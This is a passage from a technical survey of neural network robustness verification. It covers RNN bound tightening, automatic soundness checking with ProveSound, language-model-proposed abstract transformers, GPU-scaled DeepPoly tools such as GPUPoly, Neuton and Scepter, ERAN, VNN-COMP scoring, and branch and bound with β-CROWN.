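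Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. In the most common kind, the LSTM, sigmoid "gates" with outputs between 0 and 1 control how much information passes. The output of each step is σ(x) · tanh(y), where σ is the sigmoid and both x and y depend on the input. Loose bounds at one step widen the next step's input ranges, so errors build up along the sequence.

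When x and y both lie in [−1, 1], this product takes the values ±0.557 and ±0.205 at the corners. By the argument above, the two planes must be at least 0.35 apart at the centre. The box bounds are 1.11 apart, so well-chosen planes can be much tighter.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, describe how the methods developed. POPQORN (2019) was the first to bound these products by planes and trace them back to the input. Cert-RNN (2021) used ideas from DeepZ, tightened the sigmoid and tanh bounds with tangents, and treated the products case by case. Prover (2021) used linear programming to find the plane with the smallest total vertical distance from the surface at sampled points, then shifted the plane if it cut through the surface between those points. It used DeepPoly's back-substitution for the rest of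 the analysis.

Lin and colleagues' verifier, DeepPrism, considers the solid between the two planes and above the rectangle, a prism with slanted ends. Its volume is the rectangle's area times the gap between the planes at the centre. DeepPrism minimises

α · (gap at the centre) + (1 − α) · (sum of |corner height − centre height| over both planes).

The second term is a proxy for surface area and favours flatter planes. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.674 after trying values in steps of 0.001.

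Their improvement over Prover must come from the preference for flat planes or from avoiding the errors of a finite sample. They argue that Prover loses tightness by solving for the two planes separately, but nothing in their own problem links the planes, so solving for them together gives the same result. They also note that the volume term agrees with Prover's distance as the number of samples grows. Flatter planes narrow the output range but enclose somewhat more volume, much like DeepZ's choice for the sigmoid.

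The table gives the percentage verified on MNIST at ε = 0.012, with each image fed to the network in several pieces. RNN-Guard is a zonotope method from 2023.

| Layers | Units per layer | Pieces | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 4 | 40 | 45 (1.5 s) | 83 (1.8 s) |
| 2 | 32 | 4 | 25 | 49 (3.0 s) | 68 (3.6 s) |
| 3 | 32 | 4 | 20 | 25 (4.6 s) | 59 (5.3 s) |
| 1 | 128 | 4 | 62 | 86 (5.5 s) | 93 (6.2 s) |
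| 1 | 32 | 7 | 7 | 14 (2.7 s) | 53 (3.0 s) |

The gains over Prover are much smaller on other data: up to 11 points on film reviews and at most 3 in the comparisons on speech. (RNN-Guard's scores on the reviews repeat its scores on one of the speech datasets exactly, so one of the two columns is probably a copying error.)

Both verifiers can also divide the rectangle, compute planes for each part, and use gradient descent to find the best weighted average. Averaging is sound as long as every plane is valid on the whole rectangle and no weight is negative. With this refinement, the choice between Prover's objective and DeepPrism's makes little difference, and the way the rectangle is divided matters more. On the two-layer network at ε = 0.020, DeepPrism verified 18% with two triangles, 54% with four rectangles and 64% with sixteen. Using sixteen rectangles took 38 seconds, compared with 22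 for four.

### ConstraintFlow and automatic soundness checks

Each of these rules needed its own proof on paper. Developers also modify published rules to make them faster, and the original proofs don't cover the changes. ConstraintFlow is a language for writing such rules briefly enough for a program to check them. A specification defines which bounds each neuron carries, how each operation updates them, and the order in which to process the network. For example, DeepPoly's rule for an unstable ReLU with input x is one line, 0, u, 0, u(x − l)/(u − l), which lists the lower and upper numeric bounds, then the lower and upper linear bounds.

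Singh and colleagues gave the language a precise meaning in April 2025 and built ProveSound, the checker mentioned earlier. Its proofs can cover every network because a rule looks at only a few neurons, so the checker can represent those by unknowns and ignore the rest. For the ReLU rule it proceeds as follows:

1. Introduce unknowns for the input x, the output y and all their bounds.
2. Assume that the bounds on x are valid and that y = max(0, x).
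3. Apply the rule to get the new bounds on y.
4. Ask a solver, Z3, for values that satisfy the assumptions but violate a new bound.

If such values exist, they form a counterexample. Otherwise, the rule is sound wherever the ReLU appears. Some rules also replace a neuron with its own linear bound, and for these rules ProveSound adds the neurons that might appear in that bound.

Back-substitution is harder to verify because the number of steps depends on the network, so the user must supply an invariant, a statement that stays true at every step. For a lower bound, the invariant is that the current expression never exceeds the neuron's value. ProveSound checks that the invariant holds at the start and that each replacement preserves it. A poorly chosen invariant can make ProveSound reject a sound rule, but not accept an unsound one.

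ProveSound proved DeepPoly's ReLU rule in 1.5 seconds, its max-pooling rule in about 3 minutes and its affine rule in 15 minutes. Each rule needs only one proof, however many networks the certifier analyses later. Singh and colleagues also checked new designs. One allows any slope between 0 and 1 for the line below an unstable ReLU, so a single proof covers all the slopes that α-CROWN might use. Another stops back-substitution after two layers.

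ProveSound was tested by inserting random faults into the rules. It usually found them in under a second, although some faults in pooling rules took up to 30 minutes. Random faults may be easier to find than the mistakes an expert would make.

ProveSound's proofs cover networks of any depth, but only up to a maximum layer width that the user sets. This was 2,048 neurons in the main tests of affine rules and 10 for pooling. ProveSound doesn't check rules for sigmoid and tanh, because their exponentials can make the solver's problem undecidable. The paper lists the DeepZ rule for unstable ReLUs as the flat band from 0 to u, so the proof of that rule doesn't apply to the sloped band that DeepZ uses.

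A rule may be sound but too loose to be useful. For example, HardSwish, which takes less compute than the smoother activations it replaces, is x · min(1, max(0, (x + 3)/6)). On the input range [−4, 3], the upper line of the listed DeepPoly rule reaches 21 at x = 3, where the function is 3.

### Rules proposed by a language model

With an automatic checker, the rules can come from an unreliable source. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, from November 2025, has a language model write rules in ConstraintFlow. Two of its three authors also worked on ProveSound. The prompt contains ConstraintFlow's grammar, a description of the domain and two worked examples. A parser checks each proposed rule for syntax and type errors, which a second model repairs. ProveSound then either accepts the rule or returns counterexamples.

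If every proposal fails, a cost function ranks them. It samples inputs from the counterexamples, measures how far the activation function lies outside the proposed bounds, gives more weight to inputs where the activation function is steep, and returns the largest result. The proposal with the lowest cost goes into the next prompt, along with its counterexamples.

The paper's main example is HardSigmoid, which is 0 up to x = −3, 1 from x = 3, and x/6 + 1/2 in between. The difficult case is an input range [l, u] that extends past both bends. Llama 4 Maverick's first proposal used the chord (x − l)/(u − l) as both the upper and the lower bound. On [−4, 4] this chord is x/8 + 1/2, which is 0.125 too low for an upper bound at x = 3 and 0.125 too high for a lower bound at x = −3. The weighted violation is 0.014 on this interval and 0.019 and 0.023 on two wider ones. The proposal's overall violation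 score is the largest of these, 0.023.

Sound lines for this case are

(x + 3)/(u + 3) ≤ HardSigmoid(x) ≤ (x − l)/(3 − l).

Another rejected proposal in the paper has exactly these lines. It fails in a different case, where l is below −3 but u is at most 3, because its upper line contains a stray factor of l. For l = −4, u = 2 and x = 1.5, the function equals 0.75 but the upper line gives about −0.28. The solver finds this error automatically, though a person could easily overlook it.

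The paper reports the best of several runs for each task and charts how many rounds the models needed, but it gives no success rates. GPT-5 found a sound HardSigmoid rule without any counterexamples, GPT-4o needed a few rounds, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed more. Without the cost function, Llama's rules were mostly well formed but unsound. When the repair step was removed too, many weren't well formed.

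The paper also proves that the search reaches a sound rule in finitely many steps, assuming that every step lowers the cost by a fixed amount. Nothing guarantees that the model will produce such a step, and in practice the search stops after a set number of attempts.

For ReLU and HardTanh, GPT-5's rules were equivalent to the handwritten ones and verified the same share of images. Singh and colleagues had already listed and checked a sound DeepPoly rule for HardSigmoid in April, which weakens the paper's claim that none existed. GPT-5's HardSigmoid rule verified 23% of images on a three-layer MNIST network and 100% on two nine-layer ones. These scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the networks' accuracy, and a network that gives almost every image the same label would also score 100%.

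ProveSound can't check GELU, ELU or sigmoid, so the researchers checked GPT-5's rules for these by hand and missed a mistake. The GELU rule computes its output interval from the two ends of the input range, wrongly assuming that GELU always increases. For inputs in [−3, 0] this gives roughly [−0.004, 0], although GELU falls to −0.17 in that range. The rule's linear bounds are sound, so the error matters only when a later step uses the stored interval, as when back-substitution stops early. The sigmoid rule is sound but loose. When the input can have either sign, its bounds are the constants 0 and 1, which enclose an area of 4 on [−2, 2], compared with 1.37 for DeepPoly's handwritten bounds.

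### Searching a family of sound rules

The search method of Gomber and colleagues, first released in July 2025, searches a family of candidates that are all sound. In a simplified version of the earlier program example, the analysis has two upper bounds on x − y, −1 and 9. Their weighted average, 9 − 10w, is also a valid bound for any weight w between 0 and 1, and it tightens as w increases, reaching −1 at w = 1.

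Gomber and colleagues' method can also analyse several instructions as one operation. Suppose a loop replaces x by x + y and then y by 2y. The difference x − y never changes, but an analysis that handles the two instructions separately can't prove this, even with the best possible rule for each. The method supports operations such as linear and quadratic assignments with conditions. The experiments used ordinary programs, so its value for neural networks is untested. α-CROWN's slopes give a similar family of bounds for one operation, but a person had to find that family first.

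### What a checked rule leaves unchecked

ProveSound checks only the specification, so a programmer can still make mistakes when implementing a proved rule in a large program such as ERAN or auto_LiRPA. Compiling the specification into a program avoids translating it by hand, but then the compiler has to be correct.

The proof also depends on having the correct formula for the operation. The text of Singh and colleagues' paper defines HardSwish with "min" where it should have "max", which would make the function 0 for every positive input. The rule they list fits the correct function, but a solver given the misprinted formula would have analyzed the wrong one.

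Finally, Z3 works with exact real numbers, while certifiers and networks round their results. Many good bounds touch the function they enclose, as the chord above a ReLU does at both ends, so a rounding error in the slope can put the computed line slightly on the wrong side of the function there.

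## GPUPoly and Scepter: running DeepPoly on larger networks

Most of DeepPoly's running time goes into back-substitution. For L layers of N neurons, back-substitution takes time of order L²N³, while box arithmetic takes time of order LN². Making every layer ten times as wide therefore multiplies that back-substitution time by about a thousand.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Christoph Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPUPoly, which runs DeepPoly on a graphics processor (GPU). GPUPoly performs back-substitution for a whole layer as a chain of matrix multiplications. The first matrix has a row for each neuron that needs a bound and a column for each neuron in the layer before. Multiplying it by that layer's weights gives the coefficients one layer further back. The rows are independent, so a GPU can process thousands at once.

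### Using the structure of convolutions

General matrix software wastes most of this effort on convolutional networks. A layer with 32 × 32 positions and 16 values at each position has 16,384 neurons, so a full matrix between two such layers has 268 million entries, nearly all of them zero. Müller and colleagues report that GPU versions of DeepPoly built on standard libraries run out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons.

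GPUPoly works out in advance which earlier neurons can appear in each bound. With a 3 × 3 filter, a neuron depends on a 3 × 3 window of the previous layer. If the layer before that has a 2 × 2 filter, the window grows to 4 × 4. In general, a window of width W becomes

(W − 1) · s + f

one layer further back, where f is the width of the filter and s is the stride, the number of positions that the filter moves at a time. GPUPoly stores only the coefficients inside the window. They form a small matrix without gaps, which GPUs multiply efficiently. The original DeepPoly program also skipped the zeros, but it stored each remaining coefficient with the index of its neuron, a format that suits GPUs badly.

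The saving shrinks as the bound moves towards the input. With 3 × 3 filters and stride 1, the window is 3 neurons wide after one layer, 5 after two and 7 after three. With stride 2, it grows from 3 to 7, 15 and 31 over four layers, by which point it nearly covers a CIFAR-10 image.

GPUPoly also handles residual networks, in which a layer's output goes through two paths whose results are later added together. It traces each bound back along both paths separately, then adds the resulting coefficients at the layer where the paths split.

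### Stopping once the sign is settled

GPUPoly also saves computation by skipping back-substitution for some neurons. DeepPoly already treats stable neurons exactly, so narrowing their ranges further would not change the ReLU rule. GPUPoly therefore starts with a box analysis of the whole network, then at each ReLU layer runs back-substitution only for neurons whose inputs could still have either sign. During back-substitution, it regularly evaluates the current bounds and drops any neuron whose sign they determine. It then updates the boxes for the later layers.

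In the running network, the box range of x7 is [0, 4]. This shows that the ReLU after it is active, so x9 = x7. Back-substitution would narrow the range to [0, 3] but leave the rule x9 = x7 unchanged, so GPUPoly skips it. GPUPoly does have to back-substitute x8, because its box range, [−2, 2], includes both negative and positive values. The margin between the scores is still x7 + 1, and back-substituting it to the inputs gives [1, 4], the same range as DeepPoly.

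The proof that fails with CROWN's lower bounds for x5 and x6 can succeed if the certifier keeps the box range. The boxes give x7 a lower bound of 0, so a certifier that also evaluates the margin at x7 finds that the margin is at least 1.

How much early stopping helps depends on how the network was trained. DiffAI trains for tight enclosures, so the first box analysis determines the sign of most neurons' inputs. Most neurons in PGD-trained networks still need back-substitution because PGD training does not aim for tight enclosures.

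### What GPUPoly proved

Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly with the original DeepPoly program on six networks, using the first 500 test images. Both proved the same number of properties. On an undefended MNIST network with 88,000 neurons, the median time fell from 271 seconds to 0.27 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 neurons, trained with DiffAI, it fell from 309 seconds to 4.5 milliseconds, a factor of 68,000. The paper's text gives the largest speedup on undefended networks as a factor of 250, but the listed times give at least 900. Some of the gain comes from hardware, since DeepPoly ran on a 14-core processor and GPUPoly ran on a GPU.

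The next table shows the results for residual networks on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. CROWN-IBP is a faster certifier that uses boxes for all hidden neurons and back-substitutes only from the output.

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Classified correctly | CROWN-IBP proved | GPUPoly proved | GPUPoly median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 0 | 651 | 11.7 s |
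| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 0 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 203 | 244 | 0.004 s |
| SkipNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 321 | 114 | 260 | 0.017 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 138 | 268 | 0.017 s |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 126 | 229 | 0.035 s |

The two ResNet18 networks have the same architecture, but the one trained with PGD takes over 23,000 times as long, even though its ε is a sixteenth of the other's. In a poster also titled *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Serre, Müller and colleagues report that GPUPoly is no faster than DeepPoly on PGD-trained networks. They presumably mean on the same hardware, where the main difference between the two methods is early stopping.

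On the DiffAI networks, GPUPoly's average runtime is higher than its median, because the analysis can take orders of magnitude longer than the median when early stopping fails on an image.

The proofs for the two kinds of network are also weak in different ways. ResNet34 classifies only 36% of the images correctly, and GPUPoly proves 23% of all images robust. The PGD-trained ResNet18 classifies 82% correctly, and GPUPoly proves most of these robust, but ε = 1/500 is only half a step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, so the region contains no other image stored on that scale.

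Tighter bounds help little on networks trained for a looser method. On an MNIST network trained with CROWN-IBP, CROWN-IBP's own certifier proved 9,332 of 9,820 images robust at ε = 0.3, and GPUPoly proved only six more. On the undefended MNIST network with 88,000 neurons, CROWN-IBP proved none of 9,901 images robust at ε = 8/255, while GPUPoly proved 8,885.

### Neuton: from rules to tensor programs

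GPUPoly is a handwritten program for one analysis. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) introduced Neuton, which generates such programs from rules in ConstraintFlow, the language that ProveSound checks. The rules describe one neuron at a time, but an efficient program has to process whole layers as tensors (arrays with any number of dimensions).

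The translation is easy to get wrong. For example, multiplying a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix can mean scaling the matrix's rows or its columns. Both versions run without an error, but only one matches the rule, and the other could make the certifier unsound. Neuton records what each dimension stands for and uses this to choose the right operation. The paper proves that the generated program computes the same bounds as the rules, provided that the basic tensor operations are correct.

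A literal translation would also be very slow. To replace every neuron in m expressions by its own bound, it would build an array of m × n × n numbers, where n is the number of neurons in the network, and then sum it along one dimension. For m = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the array has 10^11 entries. Neuton replaces this pattern with a matrix multiplication, which never builds the large array. It also stores coefficients in blocks that match the layers. For example, the block for a ReLU layer holds only a diagonal, and the block for a convolution holds the filter's weights once. Without these two improvements, the programs ran 30 times slower on average.

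On 32 networks, Neuton's version of DeepPoly was on average 13 times faster than the one in ERAN, the tool that contains the original program. It reached only 0.73 times the speed of the version in auto_LiRPA, the library behind α-CROWN. The main advantage of Neuton is that researchers can try new designs without writing tensor code, and the paper tests several:

- **Stopping back-substitution after p layers** takes a one-line change to the rules. On undefended networks, the proof rate generally kept rising with p. On PGD-trained networks it soon levelled off, so the later steps took time without proving more.
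- **SkipPoly** substitutes two layers at a time. It proved as much as DeepPoly on all 32 networks and was at least as fast on half of them.
- **ZID** uses DeepZ in the early layers, boxes in the middle and DeepPoly at the end. Its average proof rate was 51%, compared with 23% for boxes and 74% for DeepPoly, and it was always faster than DeepPoly.
- **ReuseCert** saves intermediate expressions from back-substitution and reuses them in later layers. It was faster than DeepPoly on 24 networks, but its average proof rate was only 53%.
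- **PolyZono** keeps both DeepPoly's bounds and a zonotope. It was slower than DeepPoly on every network and proved no more.

### Scepter: working out the structure once

Neuton's programs accept any network, so on every run they must determine which blocks to multiply and what form the result takes. Singh and colleagues' *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (November 2026) introduced Scepter, which does this once for each architecture.

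The example in the Scepter paper is a network with seven inputs, a convolution of width 3, a ReLU layer and a second convolution of width 3. Tracing an output back through the second convolution gives a window of three neurons. The ReLU layer keeps the window at three, but the coefficients no longer repeat from row to row, because each neuron has its own slope. The first convolution widens the window to five. All this depends only on the architecture, so Scepter derives the whole sequence before the analysis starts and generates a program that contains only arithmetic. The same program works for other weights and input regions, as long as the shapes of the input and the batch stay the same.

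During back-substitution, the general program replaces only neurons with nonzero coefficients and stops when none are left. Scepter instead uses the network's connections to decide which neurons to replace, so it can make this choice without the actual coefficients. It may replace some neurons whose coefficient is zero, but Singh and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the bounds in exact arithmetic. Early stopping does depend on the actual numbers, so Scepter leaves that decision in the generated program and prepares only the back-substitution that follows.

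The gain comes mostly from keeping the GPU busy. In Neuton, the GPU is often idle while the CPU determines the next operation. For DeepPoly, Scepter cut this idle time by a factor of 128, but cut the time spent moving data between the CPU and GPU by a factor of only 2.3. Scepter also saves memory by processing neurons in groups and keeping only their final bounds.

### How much faster Scepter is

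Singh and colleagues tested eight analyses on 44 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. The analyses were boxes, CROWN-IBP, DeepZ, DeepPoly, DeepPoly with early stopping (which they call BoxPoly), SkipPoly, ReuseCert and ZID. The six baselines were Neuton, auto_LiRPA, GPUPoly, ERAN and two other libraries, IVAN and LUNA. Of these, only Neuton supports all eight analyses.

Running DeepPoly on a GPU, Scepter was on average 5.69 times faster than auto_LiRPA, 6.57 times faster than GPUPoly and about 31 times faster than Neuton. On a CPU, it was 87.4 times faster than ERAN's DeepPoly and 522 times faster than ERAN's DeepZ. These are geometric means over the networks that both systems completed, and 28 of the 44 networks have fewer than 10,000 neurons. Scepter's speedup over auto_LiRPA falls from 8.5 times on these small networks to less than 2 times on those with 100,000 to a million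 neurons, where arithmetic takes up more of the time. Over the same range, its speedup over GPUPoly grows from 6 times to 9 times.

In Scepter, DeepPoly was faster than DeepZ on all 13 networks with more than 10,000 neurons that both analyses completed. In 2019, DeepZ had been several times faster than DeepPoly on convolutional networks.

The measurements also show how Scepter's gain compares with that of early stopping. The table gives the time per image in seconds, and a dash means the run did not finish.

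| Network | Training | ε | GPUPoly, full | GPUPoly, early stopping | Scepter, full | Scepter, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | DiffAI | 0.001 | 97 | 0.22 | 8.0 | 0.15 |
| ResNet18 | PGD | 0.00004 | 99 | 36 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| ResNet34 | DiffAI | 0.001 | 492 | 0.41 | 45 | 0.30 |
| ResNet50 | PGD | 0.00004 | – | 664 | 190 | 99 |
| VGG-16 | not stated | 0.000075 | – | – | 909 | 509 |

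Early stopping makes GPUPoly hundreds of times faster on the networks trained with DiffAI, a far larger speedup than switching from GPUPoly to Scepter gives. On the PGD-trained ResNet18, early stopping saves less than two thirds of GPUPoly's running time, and Scepter's faster back-substitution matters more.

### Completing an analysis and proving a property

Scepter's most striking results are in the last two rows of the table, for ResNet50 (2.94 million neurons) and VGG-16 (13.6 million). None of the DeepPoly baselines completed either network. The largest network that any of them completed was ResNet34, with 968,000 neurons.

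This comparison counts early stopping as a separate analysis. GPUPoly normally uses early stopping, and with it completed ResNet50 in 664 seconds. Since early stopping does not loosen the bounds at the ReLUs, GPUPoly can already do what DeepPoly does on that network, though more slowly. The VGG-16 result is a clearer advance because no baseline completed that network, with or without early stopping. But the full analysis only just finished within the time limit, and 100 images would take about 25 hours. Singh and colleagues also state that Scepter handles networks up to 153 times as large as its baselines do, but that figure comes from SkipPoly, for which Neuton was the only baseline.

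A program can complete an analysis and still produce bounds too loose to prove anything. Singh and colleagues write that Scepter certifies both networks, while α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines tuned slopes with branch and bound, ran out of memory on one and out of time on the other. But their evaluation reports running times for these networks, not the share of images for which the proof succeeds.

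The regions are also extremely small. For ResNet50, ε is about a hundredth of one brightness step, and for VGG-16 about a fiftieth, so a proof covers no other image with 256 brightness levels. GPUPoly's results on the PGD-trained ResNet18 used an ε 50 times larger than Scepter's on ResNet50. The two experiments on very large networks show that DeepPoly can now run at this scale, but they don't yet show that it can prove useful robustness there.

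### More proofs through input splitting

Computing bounds faster leads more directly to new proofs when a verifier needs many of them. Input splitting, for example, divides the input region into parts and analyses each one separately. The network is the same for every part, so Scepter can reuse one generated program.

Singh and colleagues ran the same splitting procedure with DeepPoly bounds from Scepter and from auto_LiRPA. One set of problems had 80 properties about the stability of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone, with a limit of 25 seconds per property. Scepter solved all 80 within 19 seconds each. auto_LiRPA solved 12 and ran out of time on the other 68, all of which Scepter proved. Scepter typically processed 6.3 million parts per second, about five times as many as auto_LiRPA.

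The number 68 depends heavily on the time limit. Both programs use the same bounds and the same search, so auto_LiRPA, at a fifth of the speed, would probably need around 100 seconds for the hardest property. A second set had 36 problems about safety certificates for control systems, with a limit of 100 seconds. Scepter proved 15 properties and auto_LiRPA 14, and both found counterexamples for another 18. Scepter was still more than three times faster on the problems that both solved, but either program could finish most of the set within the limit.

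## ERAN and the VNN-COMP competition: one tool and shared benchmarks

Most of the measurements above come from researchers who had built one of the certifiers they compared. VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020, provides another kind of evidence because teams have to solve the same problems under the same rules. ETH Zurich's first entry was ERAN, which contains the original DeepZ and DeepPoly. Later winners used fast linear bounds like DeepPoly's inside a search that splits ReLUs into cases.

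### What ERAN offers

ETH's SRI Lab develops ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks. Users can run DeepZ, DeepPoly, GPUPoly, RefineZono or RefinePoly with the same command by specifying a network, a value of ε and an analysis. RefinePoly now includes PRIMA's joint constraints. ERAN replaces AI2, and the SRI Lab asks researchers to use ERAN as the baseline.

ERAN uses a separate library, ELINA, for arithmetic on zonotopes and DeepPoly bounds. ELINA also contains general polyhedra and other domains for analysing ordinary programs. ERAN calls the commercial solver Gurobi when an analysis needs LP or MILP.

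ERAN accepts fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh or max pooling. It can read them from files in ONNX, a format for moving networks between machine-learning libraries. The input region is usually an L-infinity ball, but the user can choose others:

- a zonotope, given as a list of coefficients;
- one of ten standard properties of ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance;
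- a rotation or other geometric change, which DeepG turns into linear bounds;
- a deformation that moves each pixel by at most a distance δ, with an optional limit γ on how differently neighbouring pixels may move.

For each image, ERAN prints "Verified safe", "Verified unsafe" (with an adversarial image), or "Failed". In its complete mode, it passes the whole problem to the MILP solver, along with the ranges from DeepZ or DeepPoly. Average times for the ACAS Xu properties range from 1.1 to 111 seconds.

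ERAN's results depend on the settings and the computer. ERAN sets a time limit on the solver, so it may prove fewer images on a slower processor. For the undefended MNIST ConvSmall network, the PRIMA paper reports 640 proved images at 51 seconds each, while ERAN's documentation reports 598 at 42 seconds. Both used the same region and the same 1,000 test images, so the difference probably comes from the settings.

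The SRI Lab also published 66 trained networks, half for MNIST and half for CIFAR-10, with 110 to 967,000 units each. They include the 6×100, ConvSmall and ConvBig networks from the earlier tables. The lab supplied the first 100 test images of each dataset with them, which makes it easy to repeat an experiment on the same sample. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested their verifiers on some of these networks, and the 2021 competition had a benchmark named after ERAN.

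Development of ERAN seems to have slowed or stopped after PRIMA, its newest method, appeared in 2022. The installation instructions still list Gurobi 9.1 and TensorFlow 1.11 or later, and ERAN was not entered in the competition in 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use it as a baseline, as in the Scepter paper.

### The rules of VNN-COMP

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the current rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as 100 images for one classifier.

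Networks come as ONNX files and properties as files in VNN-LIB, a language based on the input language of general logic solvers. A VNN-LIB file describes what would count as a counterexample. For robustness, it gives the range of each pixel and the condition that some wrong label has the highest score. A tool answers "unsat" if it has proved that no such image exists, and "sat" if it has found one, which it must supply.

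The second version of VNN-LIB, which its developers announced on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025, can also express properties that relate several networks or several runs of one network.

Teams choose among Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, while the others have fewer processors and a GPU. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours. The organisers measure each tool's startup time and adjust the limits to account for it. Tools earn no extra credit for finishing before the limit.

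The scoring works as follows:

- a correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points;
- a wrong answer costs 150 points;
- a timeout, a crash or "unknown" earns 0.

On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100 and the others get proportionally less, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. A tool with a negative point total gets 0. A tool's final score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks. Benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for go into the regular track, and the rest go into an extended track.

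For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the reported counterexample. If it is valid, every tool that answered "unsat" was wrong. An "unsat" answer that no tool refutes counts as correct.

Rounding complicates this check, because the same input can violate a property on one computer and narrowly satisfy it on another. Since 2026, the rules have required the counterexample's input to lie exactly in the allowed region. If the network's outputs for that input miss the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise other tools.

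### ERAN's entries in 2020 and 2021

The first competition had no official winner. SAIL (2020), an Imperial College London group that entered two tools, describes it as a friendly event whose main purpose was to agree on and share benchmarks. ERAN's developers say it verified more benchmarks than any other tool that year.

*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* lists nine benchmarks for ERAN, including ACAS Xu and a residual network for CIFAR-10. In incomplete mode, ERAN first ran a PGD attack to look for a counterexample, then tried progressively tighter but slower analyses. The team used the same sequence for every instance of a benchmark, so ERAN could run out of time before it reached the analysis that would have worked. ERAN also needed both a fast processor and a fast GPU, and on the GPU machine one slowed the other down.

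α,β-CROWN, from the researchers behind CROWN and auto_LiRPA, won the competition in 2021. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, report that it won every year up to 2024. It won again in 2025 and 2026. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) found that both the networks and the properties became larger and more complex each year.

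ETH's later entry, MN-BaB, keeps DeepPoly's bounds and joint constraints on several neurons, but adds branch and bound, which α,β-CROWN also uses. ERAN had left all such splitting to its MILP solver.

### Branch and bound

A fast certifier that fails to prove a property can try again on smaller problems. For a ReLU network, branch and bound works like this:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, the property holds.
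2. Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron and make two subproblems, one in which its input is at least 0 and one in which it is at most 0. In each, this ReLU is exactly linear.
3. Bound each subproblem separately and discard those that are proved.
4. Split the remaining ones again, until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

Unlike AI2, branch and bound never joins the two cases. Keeping them separate is enough to prove the property of Anderson and colleagues' network, where AI2's join made the proof fail. But the number of subproblems can double with every split, so a verifier splits only where the bounds are too loose.

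A verifier can also divide the input region, as Scepter did for the quadrotor. This works well when there are few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, which has five. In an image with thousands of pixels, halving one pixel's range barely changes the bounds.

### A split on the running network

In the running network, the first score x11 is not just larger than the second score x12 but always more than twice as large. To prove this, a certifier needs a positive lower bound on

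x11 − 2x12 = x9 − x10 + 1 = x7 − x10 + 1,

where x9 = x7 because x7 is never negative. The true minimum is 1. DeepPoly replaces x10 by its upper bound, 0.5x8 + 1, and gets

x7 − 0.5x8 = 0.5x5 + 1.5x6 ≥ 0.

A bound of 0 isn't enough. Tuning the slopes can't improve it, and neither can a linear program with triangle relaxations, because the triangles allow x5 = x6 = 0 together with x10 = 1. In the real network, x10 is 0 whenever x5 and x6 are both 0.

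Splitting on the sign of x8 settles the question:

- If x8 ≥ 0, then x10 = x8 = x5 − x6, and the expression becomes 2x6 + 1, which is at least 1.
- If x8 ≤ 0, then x10 = 0, and the expression becomes x5 + x6 + 1, which is also at least 1.

Both subproblems give the true minimum after a single split. Splitting on x3 instead would prove only the half where x3 is negative, because x5 and x10 are both 0 there. In the other half, x8 can still have either sign, so x10's chord remains and the bound is still no higher than 0.

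### How β-CROWN uses the conditions

The two subproblems above needed only the new linear rule for x10. Often a verifier also needs the condition that defines the subproblem. Plain back-substitution ignores this condition because its final step minimizes over the whole input region, including inputs that belong to the other subproblem. A linear program could include the condition, but solving thousands of linear programs takes too long. In 2021 Wang and colleagues introduced β-CROWN, which builds the condition into back-substitution.

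Let f be the quantity to bound and z the input of the split neuron. In the half where z ≥ 0, subtracting a non-negative multiple of z can only lower f. So for any β ≥ 0,

min of f over the half with z ≥ 0 is at least min of (f − βz) over the whole region X.

In the other half, where z ≤ 0, the term is +βz. Each split has its own β. During back-substitution, the verifier adds each term when it reaches the split neuron's layer, then continues as before.

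Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, as does every slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier therefore tunes both by gradient ascent, which gives α,β-CROWN its name. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed on a piece, the best values of β give the exact minimum there, by linear programming duality.

CROWN's failed proof on the running network shows the effect. CROWN uses x7 ≥ 2x1 and gets a lower bound of −1 on the margin x9 + 1. Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of x7.

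If x7 ≤ 0, then x9 = 0 and the margin is 1. If x7 ≥ 0, then x9 = x7 and the margin is x7 + 1. Without the condition, back-substitution turns this into 2x1 + 1, which still falls to −1, although x7 cannot be negative in this half. With β, the expression to bound is

x7 + 1 − βx7 = (1 − β)x7 + 1 ≥ 2(1 − β)x1 + 1 ≥ 2β − 1, for β between 0 and 1.

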